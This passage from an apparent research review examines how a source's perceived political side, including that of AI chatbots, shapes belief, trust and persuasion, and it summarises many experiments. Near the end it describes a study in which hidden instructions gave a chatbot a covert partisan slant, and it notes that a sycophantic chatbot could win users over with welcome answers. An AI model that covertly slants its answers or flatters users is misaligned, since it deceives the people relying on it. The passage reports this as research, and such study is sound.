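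The speed of the effect matters for chatbots, because people's ideas about which side a chatbot is on are often new and loosely held. But the statements about Spain and Greece weren't attributed to anyone, so the experiment shows how people respond to a claim that suits their side, not how they respond to a source that does.

### A news brand at the top of the page

To test the effect of a source alone, researchers need a claim that suits neither party. Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*, took one from the 2017 debate over congressional Republicans' bills to replace President Obama's health insurance law. The law lets young adults stay on their parents' insurance until they turn 26, a rule that is popular in both parties and that the Republican bills kept.

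On 21 and 22 July 2017, Clayton and colleagues showed 3,932 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a three-sentence excerpt from a news article about health care bills. The excerpt had a large header for CNN, the favourite network of consistent liberals, a large header for Fox News, the favourite of consistent conservatives, or no header. For half of the participants, the last sentence correctly said that the bills kept the age limit of 26 for young people's coverage. For the other half, it falsely said that young people would lose their coverage at 18. Everyone then rated the accuracy of the false statement from 1 to 4.

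Having just read the false sentence affected people's ratings by far the most, and the network had almost no effect. Republicans were not significantly less likely to believe the false sentence when it came from CNN. Among Democrats, a Fox News header reduced the effect of the false sentence by a statistically significant 0.20 points, but the difference between the two parties was not significant.

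Clayton and colleagues conclude that content matters more than source. Readers tended to believe whichever version they had read, true or false, regardless of which network's name was on it. This doesn't mean that truth matters more than politics. If chatbots work similarly, many users will believe a wrong answer even when they think the chatbot favours the other party.

The experiment can't fully rule out a source effect, partly because it used only one short article on one issue. Some participants may also have treated the final question as a test of whether they had read the article, in which case their answers don't show what they believed. Clayton and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because earlier research found nearly identical results for these workers and ordinary poll respondents.

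The experiment could also have missed a modest partisan effect of a network's name because few people read each version of the article. The sample contained 2,107 Democrats and 1,079 Republicans, but with six versions, only about 350 Democrats and 180 Republicans read each one. If ratings varied by about one point from person to person, the parties would have had to differ by roughly a third of a point for the difference to be statistically significant.

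Still, the result fits the many studies in which publishers' names made little difference. Politicians' names seem to matter more. Pennycook and Rand cite an experiment in which attributing a false claim to Trump made his supporters more likely to believe it and Democrats less likely. One reason may be that people know roughly where a politician stands on everything. A network's logo is a vaguer clue to its politics, and most chatbots' names are probably vaguer still.

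But network names can change how slanted an article seems. Clayton and colleagues cite research in which people read identical transcripts about the 2004 election and thought the one labelled Fox News was more favourable to George W. Bush than the one labelled CNN. A reader can think a source is biased and still believe its facts.

### When a party leader disagrees

A leader's opinion is a stronger cue than a logo, and political scientists have long known that people tend to shift their views towards it. They disagree about why. One theory is that hearing the leader's position triggers party loyalty, and people then stop listening to arguments against it. Another is that the leader's position is useful information to people who share the leader's values and haven't studied the issue.

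Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested the first theory in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021 they asked more than 5,000 Americans, all Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden, about policy issues such as the death penalty and tariffs on Chinese goods. The study covered 24 issues and used 48 persuasive messages, and each person rated their opinion on five of the issues on a seven-point scale. Before answering, people saw their party leader's position, a message with arguments against that position, both, or neither.

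Comparing these four conditions can show whether loyalty blocks arguments. In a hypothetical example, Republicans who see neither Trump's position nor the arguments rate a policy 4.0 on average. Learning that Trump supports it raises the rating to 4.6, and reading arguments against it lowers the rating to 3.7. If people who see both treat them as separate pieces of evidence, the rating should be about 4.3, because the arguments still lower it by 0.3 points. If knowing Trump's position makes people ignore the arguments, the rating should stay near 4.6.

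The results matched the first pattern. Leaders' positions moved people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about equally well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) gives waterboarding as an example. Some Trump voters read that, according to a Senate report, the technique had rarely produced reliable intelligence. They moved towards the message by a similar amount whether or not they knew that Trump approved of waterboarding. The pattern held across issues and demographic groups, and it held up under additional checks when Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (2024).

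Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about partisan chatbots. People learned only their leader's position, whereas in real life they also hear reasons for it from politicians and friendly media, and those reasons might weaken an opposing argument in a way that the position alone doesn't. More importantly, the leader was a third party who disagreed with the message but hadn't written it. A user who thinks the chatbot itself favours the other party may wonder whether it has chosen its facts to mislead her, and Tappin and colleagues' readers had no particular reason to suspect that.

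The finding is still strong evidence against the idea that party loyalty shuts down reasoning. It also means that leaders and arguments can both strongly influence opinion at the same time. Someone who tested only the influence of leaders would find an effect and might wrongly conclude that arguments have none.

Research on vaccines has had similar results. *Endorsements vs. information*, which reports experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that Trump's endorsement in October 2020 made Republicans keener on vaccination and Democrats less keen. Information about how well the vaccines worked raised people's willingness by similar amounts among strong Republicans, strong Democrats and everyone in between.

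### Which form of the claim survives

A source's party affects people's trust in it more than it affects their opinions. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, than one from the other party, but their support for the policy was only 0.37 points higher when the messenger was from their own party. Among Democrats, the differences were 1.26 points for trust and 0.41 for support. In both parties, sharing a party with the messenger raised trust roughly three times as much as it raised support, so measuring only trust would greatly overstate how far people follow their own side.

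Politics can outweigh truth when a claim suits or offends readers and they can't easily tell whether it is true, as with many political claims. The case that a source's politics can outweigh truth is much weaker. A familiar leader's name can shift opinions more than a short argument does, but the argument still has an effect, and a news brand's name seems to do little to make people believe a specific fact. Some experiments on correcting rumours have even found that people can give extra weight to what political opponents say.

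The voter's belief in the 12 percent figure should therefore depend less on the chatbot's side than on whether the number sounds plausible and suits her party. She would probably have believed it from a neutral chatbot too. The chatbot's side would be more likely to affect how much she says she trusts the chatbot.

These experiments don't show whether people would forgive a mistake by a source on their own side, because participants never saw a source's record build up over time. The nearest evidence is about dishonesty and comes from *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*. Reins and Wiegmann ran two experiments with 1,040 people and found that sharing a deceptive politician's party had only a weak effect on whether people called the deception a lie. People can evidently recognise a falsehood from their own side when they have the facts in front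 of them, though they may still trust the politician.

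## Loyalty to one's own side or dislike of the other

Comparing only friends with opponents doesn't show whether people trust their own side more than a neutral source (an in-group bonus) or trust the other side less (an out-group penalty). If there is an in-group bonus, a chatbot can gain influence by taking a side. If there is only an out-group penalty, taking a side gains it no influence with users on that side and loses it influence with the rest.

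If only the out-group penalty is real, the voter with the crime figure would start out trusting her chatbot no more than a neutral one. She would still believe it more than a chatbot she thought favoured the other party, but only because she distrusts that one.

### Why an experiment needs a neutral source

A study could attribute the same claim to an in-group, neutral or out-group source and measure how many points each source moves people's belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives three invented results.

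| What is really going on | In-group source | Neutral source | Out-group source | Bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a penalty | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Only a bonus | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Some of each | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Without a neutral source, researchers would see 10 and 6 in every row and couldn't tell the rows apart. Yet a chatbot's maker would want to know which row is true. If half of the users are on each side, a chatbot that takes a side moves the average user by 8 points in all three cases. A neutral chatbot moves them by 10 points in the top row, 6 in the middle row and 8 in the bottom row. So taking a side reduces its influence if there is only a penalty and increases it if there is only a bonus. (A company that sells to one party's supporters, as Gab does, can ignore the penalty, but it still needs a bonus to do better than a neutral rival.)

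Many experiments measure only loyalty to one's own side or only dislike of the other. For example, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning of bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, but that doesn't imply that an AI becomes more persuasive by seeming friendly.

Choosing a neutral comparison is also hard. Researchers can name no source, name a respected nonpartisan organisation or invent a stranger with no visible politics. People may credit only the organisation with expertise, so they could believe an in-group source more than the stranger but no more than the organisation.

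### Corrections on Twitter

Some of the most direct evidence comes from corrections of false tweets. Diego Reinero, a psychologist at Princeton, and four colleagues ran three experiments with 1,217 people, which the journalism publication Nieman Lab described. Participants rated how much they believed a tweet containing a false claim, saw someone else's tweet correcting it, and then rated the first tweet again.

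The tweets came from famous politicians such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump in one experiment, from obscure party figures in another, and from ordinary Twitter users in the last. The experiments with obscure figures and ordinary users also included neutral sources, such as the Pew Research Center and users whose profiles gave no hint of their politics.

Corrections lowered belief in false claims slightly on average, by 3.7 points out of 100 when famous politicians made them, 9.3 points when obscure ones did and 5.9 points when ordinary users did. After a correction, people moved towards the truth about half the time and didn't move about a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter they believed the false claim more than before, which researchers call a backfire. Corrections from political opponents were 52% more likely to backfire.

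The comparison with neutral sources suggests that people mainly penalize the other side. Reinero and his colleagues conclude that people were more receptive to corrections from their own side or from neutral sources than from opponents. People may also favor their own side, since Nieman Lab's account of the experiment with ordinary users puts fellow partisans ahead of neutral users. In *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*, Duke, one of the co-authors, calls corrections from one's own side the most effective kind, and adds that the difficulty is getting people to correct their own party.

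The bonus was clearer for the false claims themselves. In the experiment with obscure politicians, participants believed claims from their own side's politicians most, claims from neutral organisations less, and claims from opponents least. This held even when they didn't recognise the politician's name. But politicians' tweets tend to say things that suit their party, so some of the bonus may come from participants agreeing with the message, whoever sent it.

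The backfires are weaker evidence than they seem. People who rate the same claim twice often give slightly different answers, so some ratings will rise after a correction by chance. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found that the claims that seemed to backfire most were largely those people rated inconsistently. Across many experiments, corrections almost never increase belief in a claim on average, according to *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*.

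Random variation alone wouldn't explain why opponents' corrections backfired more often than friends', but it could if opponents' corrections also lowered belief less on average. Suppose a friend's correction lowers belief by 9 points on average and an opponent's by 3, and each person's change varies randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 27% of people would then rate the claim higher after a friend's correction, and about 42% after an opponent's. Backfires would increase by more than 50% even though no correction caused anyone to believe the claim more strongly. The 52% increase is therefore good evidence that people discount corrections from opponents, but not that such corrections strengthen their false beliefs.

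The figure was even larger in the experiment with famous politicians, where opponents' corrections were 93% more likely to backfire. But the corrector and the politician being corrected always belonged to different parties, so Democrats who saw a Republican make a correction also saw a Democrat accused of a falsehood. They may have been defending the Democrat as much as discounting the Republican.

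If a voter dismisses a colleague's correction because it comes from the other side, a chatbot on her side keeps her trust even if she feels no loyalty to it. Distrust of the people who point out a chatbot's mistakes can protect it just as well as extra trust in the chatbot itself.

In February 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter, Wang and Feldman tested tags that corrected false information in tweets (*Source Matters*, 2025). Attributing a correction to a politically friendly source didn't make it more effective, but attributing it to an unfriendly source made it less persuasive, especially among Democrats. Attributing it to Twitter itself also made it less persuasive. Republicans held more false beliefs regardless of who made the correction.

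Most of Wang and Feldman's respondents paid little attention to where the correction came from, which would hide a small bonus, but the penalty still showed up. The Twitter result is a warning for AI companies, because people can discount a company as a source even if it belongs to no party. Chatbot users at least know which product they have opened, though they may not think about its politics while using it.

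### Fact-checkers with a party label

In another experiment, warnings from a fact-checker on the other political side worked as well as warnings from one on the reader's own side. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, showed 216 Americans six real and six fake political headlines, laid out as Facebook posts. Half of each kind suited liberals and half suited conservatives. Some participants saw warnings on the fake headlines from a "Blue Fact-Checker", some from a "Red Fact-Checker", and the rest saw no warnings. Participants first read that the Blue one leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false, or the reverse for the Red one, and the researchers checked that they had understood.

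Participants rated the fake headlines' accuracy from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.31 without warnings, 2.34 with warnings from a fact-checker on their side and 2.31 with warnings from one on the other side. The warnings made the most difference to fake headlines that participants wanted to believe. The average rating of these headlines fell from 4.24 to 2.64 with a fact-checker on their side and to 2.81 with one on the other side. The difference between the two fact-checkers was not statistically significant.

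Lee and colleagues didn't include a neutral fact-checker, so they couldn't separate the bonus for a friend from the penalty for an opponent. The gap between friend and opponent is the sum of the two, and here it was almost zero, so both must have been small unless one had the opposite of its usual sign. But each group had only about 70 people, so the experiment could have missed a gap of a few tenths of a point.

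The fact-checkers may have avoided a penalty because they are supposed to know how to check claims, while politicians have an obvious interest in calling the other side's claims false. The warnings also included explanations taken from real fact-checking sites, so participants could judge the reasons for themselves. A chatbot that explains its answer is more like these fact-checkers than like a politician correcting a rival in a tweet, which is a reason to expect a smaller penalty for such chatbots than the Twitter experiments suggest.

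The fact-checkers also flagged fake headlines from both sides, including ones that suited their own. Conservatives gave their lowest rating, 1.73, to pro-liberal fakes flagged by the Blue Fact-Checker, compared with 2.45 when these had no warning. Lee and colleagues suggest that a source seems more objective when it criticises its own side. The political scientist Adam Berinsky had earlier found that corrections of political rumours worked better when they came from such unlikely sources.

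Other evidence for this is thin. *Processing political misinformation* attributed corrections of Trump's false claims to Democrats, Republicans or a nonpartisan fact-checking website. The corrector's party made less difference than the researchers had expected. Only Republicans who didn't support Trump were somewhat more likely to update their beliefs when the correction came from a Republican.

If unlikely sources do have an advantage, users may believe a partisan chatbot most when it tells them something unwelcome to its own side. A conservative might believe a chatbot he considers liberal when it rejects a liberal claim. The voter might also find a figure that embarrasses her party more convincing if it comes from a chatbot she thinks favours that party.

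### When a penalty is loyalty in disguise

When people turn against a policy proposal after hearing that the other party supports it, they may be acting out of loyalty to their own party rather than dislike of the other. Most people don't know their party's position on every proposal. They may guess from the other party's support that their own party opposes the proposal, and then follow their own party.

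The political scientists Fowler and Howell tested this in *Updating amidst Disagreement* by telling people both parties' positions, chosen at random. Once people knew where their own party stood, the other party's support for a policy tended to move them towards it, though less than their own party's support did. This suggests that when people seem to reject a policy because the other party supports it, they are mostly following their own party.

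Sevenans and van Erkel (2025), in *How Out-Party Cues Cause Citizens to Shift Their Policy Preferences*, found that dislike of a party also affects voters' policy views. They asked voters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, about proposals such as making all convicts serve their full sentence. Five months later they asked again, after telling some of them what a party they disliked thought of the proposal. Compared with voters who weren't told, these voters moved away from the disliked party's position. Some of this shift came from voters guessing, sometimes wrongly, what their own party thought. But some remained after the researchers accounted for those guesses, and it appeared even among people who disliked the other party only mildly.

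The Belgian result is tentative because Sevenans and van Erkel didn't control what people guessed about their own party. Some other factor could have influenced both those guesses and people's opinions, distorting the split between loyalty and dislike. The main comparison involved 473 people, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. But they used the parties' real positions, which makes their experiment more realistic than one that assigns positions at random.

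Loyalty disguised as dislike of the other side probably matters little for factual claims. Parties have positions on sentencing but not on what the crime rate was last year, so a Republican who hears a crime figure from a Democrat can't infer much about his own party's view. If he discounts the figure, it is probably because he distrusts the Democrat.

The evidence for a bonus on policy questions also applies only loosely to chatbots. The Flemish voters moved towards their own party's position when told what it was, and people do this partly because they want to agree with their party. A chatbot that leans towards a party can't speak for it, so agreeing with the chatbot isn't a way of being loyal to the party. Suspicion of a source carries over more easily, since anyone can suspect a chatbot of picking facts to suit the other side. For factual questions, then, an out-group penalty seems more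 likely than a bonus, and a chatbot's maker shouldn't count on one.

### Anger without a change of source

A person's feelings about the other party can also change how they treat evidence, even when the source stays the same. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025, British Journal of Political Science) reports two experiments with 6,020 Americans in total. Both used short articles claiming that President Obama's health insurance law was either slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs.

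In the first experiment, in May 2016, 1,514 people read an article for the law, an article against it, or one on an unrelated subject. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the evidence, including evidence their party wouldn't like. The effects had mostly disappeared 80 days later, and those of welcome evidence lasted no longer than those of unwelcome evidence.

The second experiment, in August 2018, added hostility as a factor. Before reading the articles, some of the 4,506 participants wrote about why they preferred their own party and disliked the other, while the rest wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party. This made the first group's gap in warmth towards the two parties 6 to 7 degrees wider than the second group's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Kim also wrote two versions of each article with the same evidence, one civil and one that insulted the opposing side,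 for example by calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

Participants in the calm condition, who had criticised their own party and read a civil article, moved 6 points towards unwelcome evidence and 4 points towards welcome evidence. Those in the hostile conditions, who had done a partisan writing task, read insults or both, moved 3 points towards unwelcome evidence and 7 points towards welcome evidence. The same evidence brought Democrats and Republicans slightly closer together in the calm condition and pushed them about 5 points further apart in the hostile ones.

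Kim's explanation is that hostility gives people a motive to defend their side. Someone who has just been thinking about what is wrong with the other party doesn't want to concede a point to it, so she looks harder for flaws in evidence that helps it and accepts evidence that helps her own side without much checking. She can do this without thinking any worse of whoever supplied the evidence. The partisan writing task had no measurable effect on people's views of the health law when they didn't also read about it, which suggests that hostility changed how they handled the evidence.

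The insults are weaker support for this than the writing task. An article that calls Republicans idiots also reveals which side its author is on, so it changes how readers see the source as well as their mood, while the writing task changed only the readers. In one especially clear comparison, a civil article in favour of the law moved Republicans by 6 points if they had criticised their own party, and not at all if they had criticised the Democrats. Any single comparison like this is fairly noisy, but the average across all the hostile conditions is more reliable.

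The experiment also doesn't show whether loyalty or dislike caused the result, because the partisan writing task asked people both to praise their own party and to criticise the other. The comparison group may also have been unusually open-minded, since its members had just complained about their own party. Kim's first experiment makes this less of a concern, because its participants did no writing and still accepted unwelcome evidence. Both experiments used online volunteers and covered one issue, apart from a smaller test on the economy that gave results like those of the first experiment.

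The voter's response to a chatbot could therefore change from day to day even if the chatbot does not. If she asks about the state budget after watching an attack ad, she may reject an answer that she would have accepted the day before. A researcher who followed her through a campaign might blame the chatbot's earlier mistake instead of the ad. Survey experiments run in calm conditions may also overstate how readily people accept unwelcome facts from chatbots during an election.

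### Animosity and sharing

Dislike of the other party could also explain why people spread false claims. A 2021 study by Mathias Osmundsen and colleagues found that people with more negative views of the other party shared more false news. They concluded that partisans share news that suits their side mainly because they feel hostile towards the other party. But this was a correlation, and people who dislike the other party more may also follow more politics and see more partisan news, either of which could make them share more.

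*Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by changing how people felt about the other party. In May 2021, participants played a game with a fictitious player they thought belonged to that party. The player could give them money, which the researchers tripled, and the participants then decided how much to return. The player gave some participants $8 in both rounds and gave others nothing. Participants then rated how likely they would be to share real and false political headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6.

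The generous player made people feel warmer towards the other party. Their affective polarization was 0.15 standard deviations lower than that of people whose player gave nothing, which Calianos and colleagues equate to undoing about seven years of its growth in the United States. But their willingness to share false headlines didn't fall. It was 0.12 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and their willingness to share true headlines was 0.11 points higher. The gap between the two, which measures how much people favour true news, changed by only 0.009 points.

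This is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one, because the margin of error on that last figure is about 0.13 points either way. The analysis covered 785 people who used Facebook or Twitter and said they shared political news there, so it doesn't apply to everyone. Kim's writing task changed feelings about twice as much as the game did, measured roughly in years of growth in polarization.

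The evidence on belief is less settled than the evidence on sharing. In 2024, the political scientist Libby Jenke used the same game and measured belief in false claims. She estimated with a statistical model that reducing affective polarization reduces belief in misinformation. According to Calianos and colleagues, that estimate depends on the unlikely assumption that nothing else influences both people's feelings and their beliefs. When they compared the groups in Jenke's data directly, they found no effect of the game on belief.

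A person may also share a claim about the other party that she doesn't believe, because it is funny or damaging. Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan attitudes and the motivation behind the spread of misleading information*, found that partisan attitudes made it harder to correct people's mistaken beliefs, and that people then spread misleading information because they believed it. They didn't find evidence that partisan attitudes lead people to spread claims they know are probably false.

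That fits with Pennycook and Rand's finding that people often share headlines without considering whether they are true, since someone who hasn't thought about accuracy isn't knowingly spreading a falsehood. It also means that how often people share a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to how many believe it. If the voter posts a screenshot of the 12 percent figure to annoy her colleague, she may believe it, or she may not have considered whether it is true.

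## What a perceived side does to a chatbot's influence

To test how a chatbot's perceived side affects its influence, researchers have to change what people think of the chatbot while keeping its answers equally good. They have done this by accusing a chatbot of bias, naming the country it comes from, and having it speak as a Democrat or a Republican. None of these experiments varied how often the chatbot was right, so they can show whether people are initially more influenced by a chatbot they see as being on their side, but not whether they keep believing it after it makes mistakes.

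### Accusing a chatbot of bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, report the full results of the experiment in which a short warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves and that limits on rent increases improve the supply of affordable housing. The claims didn't all suit the same party. The analysis covers the 2,144 people who agreed at least moderately with one or more of them.

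Each person discussed one of these claims with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to persuade the person of the economists' view with whatever arguments and tone would work best, but not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random.

| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Share of the fall without a warning |
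|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 100% |
| A warning that AI systems can be biased, without saying which way | 1.17 | 98% |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 77% |
| A similar warning, plus facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 | 72% |

In the strongest warning, Republicans saw a photo of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi, and read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler. Democrats saw a photo of him with Trump and read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The photos were genuine and the statements were true.

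Warning people that the chatbot might be biased, without saying in which direction, hardly reduced its persuasiveness. In a draft of the paper, DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate the reduction at 0.026 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. People evidently discount a chatbot when they hear that it is biased against their own party, but not much when they hear only that it might be biased. The details about Altman added little. The strong warning, which included them, cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16–40%) and the lighter one by 23% (9–35%), so the two could easily be equally effective.

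The strong warning also made people less likely to drop the misconception completely. Among those who had firmly held it, 34.4% did so when they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

Still, the chatbot kept about 72% of its effect on people who had just read that it was biased against them. The real share may be slightly lower, because everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT about a claim they had endorsed, and some people will endorse a claim less firmly when asked again, whatever happens in between. If, for example, that accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in every group, the conversation itself moved people by 1.0 points without a warning and by 0.66 after the strong one, so the chatbot kept 66% of its effect. The 0.34-point difference between the groups doesn't depend on this, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

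DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the warning's effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people who greatly disliked the other party and people who didn't. Whether the misconception suited the person's own party also made no clear difference. These subgroup comparisons are noisy, so they could have missed modest differences.

### How people resist a chatbot they distrust

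People who hear that a chatbot is against them might ignore it to save effort. To find out whether they did, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more argumentative, then which was more dismissive. A statistical model turned these judgements into a score for each person, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

People who had seen the strong warning wrote and argued more than people who had seen no warning. The researchers found little sign that the warned group dismissed the chatbot. The strong warning resembles Kim's experiments on the health insurance law in some ways. Partisan hostility probably worked similarly there, by making people look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. Arguing also gives the chatbot a chance to answer. A person who gets a reasonable reply to her objections may shift her view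 anyway, which could partly explain why so much of the effect survived.

The accusation reduced persuasion more than a party leader's disagreement did in the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, where arguments worked equally well whether or not people knew that their leader opposed them. This makes sense, because the accusation was about the speaker and the leader was only a third party. The accusation reduced persuasion less than Kim's hostile conditions did, which halved the effect of unwelcome evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that Kim's readers got less information and met more hostility.

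The strong warning also lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, while it reduced actual persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations. People may therefore have believed they resisted somewhat more than they did.

### Whether a friendly side adds anything

No group in this experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the 28% is only an out-group penalty. The comparison group wasn't perfectly neutral, because even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against them. Some of them will already have believed the accusation before reading it.

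Studies of chatbots that share the user's politics have mostly measured trust. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports five studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. Both conservatives and liberals trusted chatbots more when the chatbots shared their politics, and a statistical analysis suggests this was because people saw those chatbots as more similar to themselves. When the researchers directly made a chatbot seem more similar to the user, people trusted it more and had a stronger intention to use it.

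This is good evidence that a chatbot's perceived side affects trust, in two countries with quite different party systems. But the gap in trust between a liberal chatbot and a conservative one combines any bonus for sharing a person's side with any penalty for being on the other side. A gap in trust also doesn't imply an equal gap in influence, as the solar geoengineering experiment showed for human messengers.

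Only one result in the five studies is about behaviour. In the last study, participants could donate real money, and the chatbot's recommendations influenced the donations of people who didn't know the charity. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Recommendations plausibly matter most when people have no other information, which is often the case with political questions, but people are easily persuaded about a charity.

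In the first experiment of *Artificial Ideologies*, a conference paper from August 2026, 483 people used either an AI assistant that shared their views on politics, race or gender, or a neutral one. They judged the assistant that shared their views more objective than the neutral one, and that judgement accounted for their greater willingness to let it make decisions.

This result makes sense if people don't equate objectivity with balance. Someone who believes her own views are correct will see agreement with them as a sign of accuracy and a balanced answer as a failure to admit the truth. This also makes surveys of perceived neutrality harder to interpret. Most British users of political chatbots called them neutral, but some may have meant that the chatbots agreed with them.

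The paper's evidence on persuasion is weaker. In a second experiment, 636 people used an assistant that was neutral or on their side, received a message from it that went against their views, and then voted on a zoning measure. Liberals who got the AI's recommendation were less likely to support the measure, while conservatives' support didn't change. An effect found only among liberals and on one local issue isn't much evidence that an AI is generally more persuasive when people see it as on their side, and the liberals may simply have found the argument good.

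### A foreign chatbot

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested a group boundary that most people feel strongly, between their own country and a rival. In April 2026 they introduced 403 Americans to a new chatbot. Half read that an American company had developed it and called it DiscoveryAI, and the other half read that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese company. Both were really OpenAI's GPT-4o.

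Participants first said how much they agreed with a statement, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against their position for three rounds. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Before the conversation, Liu and colleagues measured functionality trust, the belief that a system is competent, and human-like trust, the belief that it is honest and means well. People thought the Chinese chatbot was as competent as the American one, but their human-like trust in it was 0.26 standard deviations lower.

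That suspicion didn't carry over into the debate. People changed their views by about the same amount whichever country they thought the chatbot came from. They also conceded points and argued back about as often, and afterwards rated the two chatbots about equally objective. People with an inflated sense of their nation's greatness changed their views less than others did, but they resisted the American chatbot as much as the Chinese one.

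This does not really contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison, because the sample was too small. Liu and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.28 standard deviations. The conversations moved people by 0.59, so if the Chinese label had reduced that by 28%, the difference would have been only about 0.17. The researchers also used a Bayesian method to compare the evidence for a difference with the evidence for none. The evidence favoured no difference by about 12 to 1 overall, but by only 3.5 to 1 on the political topic, where a foreign source would worry people most. So the label clearly had no large effect, but it could have had one as large as the warning's.

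There are also reasons to expect a label to have less effect than a warning. The introduction praised each chatbot as an example of its country's innovation and did not suggest that the chatbot would mislead anyone. The Chinese chatbot also argued for government surveillance with its opponents and against it with its supporters, so a participant who suspected a Chinese agenda would have had trouble identifying it. In their warning, DiGiuseppe and Robison told people which way to expect the answers to lean on subjects close to the one they were about to discuss.

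*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a similar split between trust and influence in two experiments with 1,223 people. Researchers tried to discredit AI as a source before people read a misleading article. This lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. The article influenced people whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

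### A chatbot that belongs to a party

A chatbot can also claim to belong to a political party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Do Won Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's party separately from its opinions. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then discussed it with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

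The design can show whether people react to a chatbot's party or to its opinions, which usually match. The ratings below, which people gave afterwards on five-point scales, are differences from the group whose chatbot was on their side and agreed with them.

| The chatbot | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics with that party's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, agrees | baseline | baseline |
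| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Averaged over the table, disagreement lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points, while belonging to the other party lowered it by only about 0.1. People were much more satisfied with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them than with one from their own party that didn't. When the chatbot disagreed, they were no more satisfied if it was on their side. Party had a larger effect on willingness, lowering it by about 0.6 points compared with 0.2 for disagreement, but that question was about the party's supporters, not the chatbot.

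The voter with the crime figure may therefore like her chatbot mostly because it gives her answers she welcomes. If so, a sycophantic chatbot could win her over without any party label, and one that claimed to be a loyal member of her party could lose her favour with one unwelcome answer.

People's positions barely changed in any of the four groups. The chatbot on the person's own side was no more persuasive than the other one, but this is weak evidence about persuasion in general, because Kim and colleagues designed the conversations to change how people felt about the parties rather than to win an argument. People had also chosen the issues because they cared about them, and had just put their positions in writing.

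The party labels did affect how people felt about the parties, though. A chatbot labelled as an opponent raised people's warmth towards the other party by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when it agreed with them, and one labelled as an ally lowered their warmth towards their own party by 2.3 points when it disagreed. People thus treated the chatbot as evidence about real Democrats and Republicans, even though they knew it was an AI. These effects had faded when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. More than a quarter of participants misjudged the chatbot's stance, and the effects on polarization were somewhat larger when Kim and colleagues left them out.

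### Slanted answers without a label

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now old. Hidden instructions made it answer as a liberal for some participants and as a conservative for others, and a third group got an ordinary version. Nobody told participants which side the chatbot was on, so they could learn it only from its answers.

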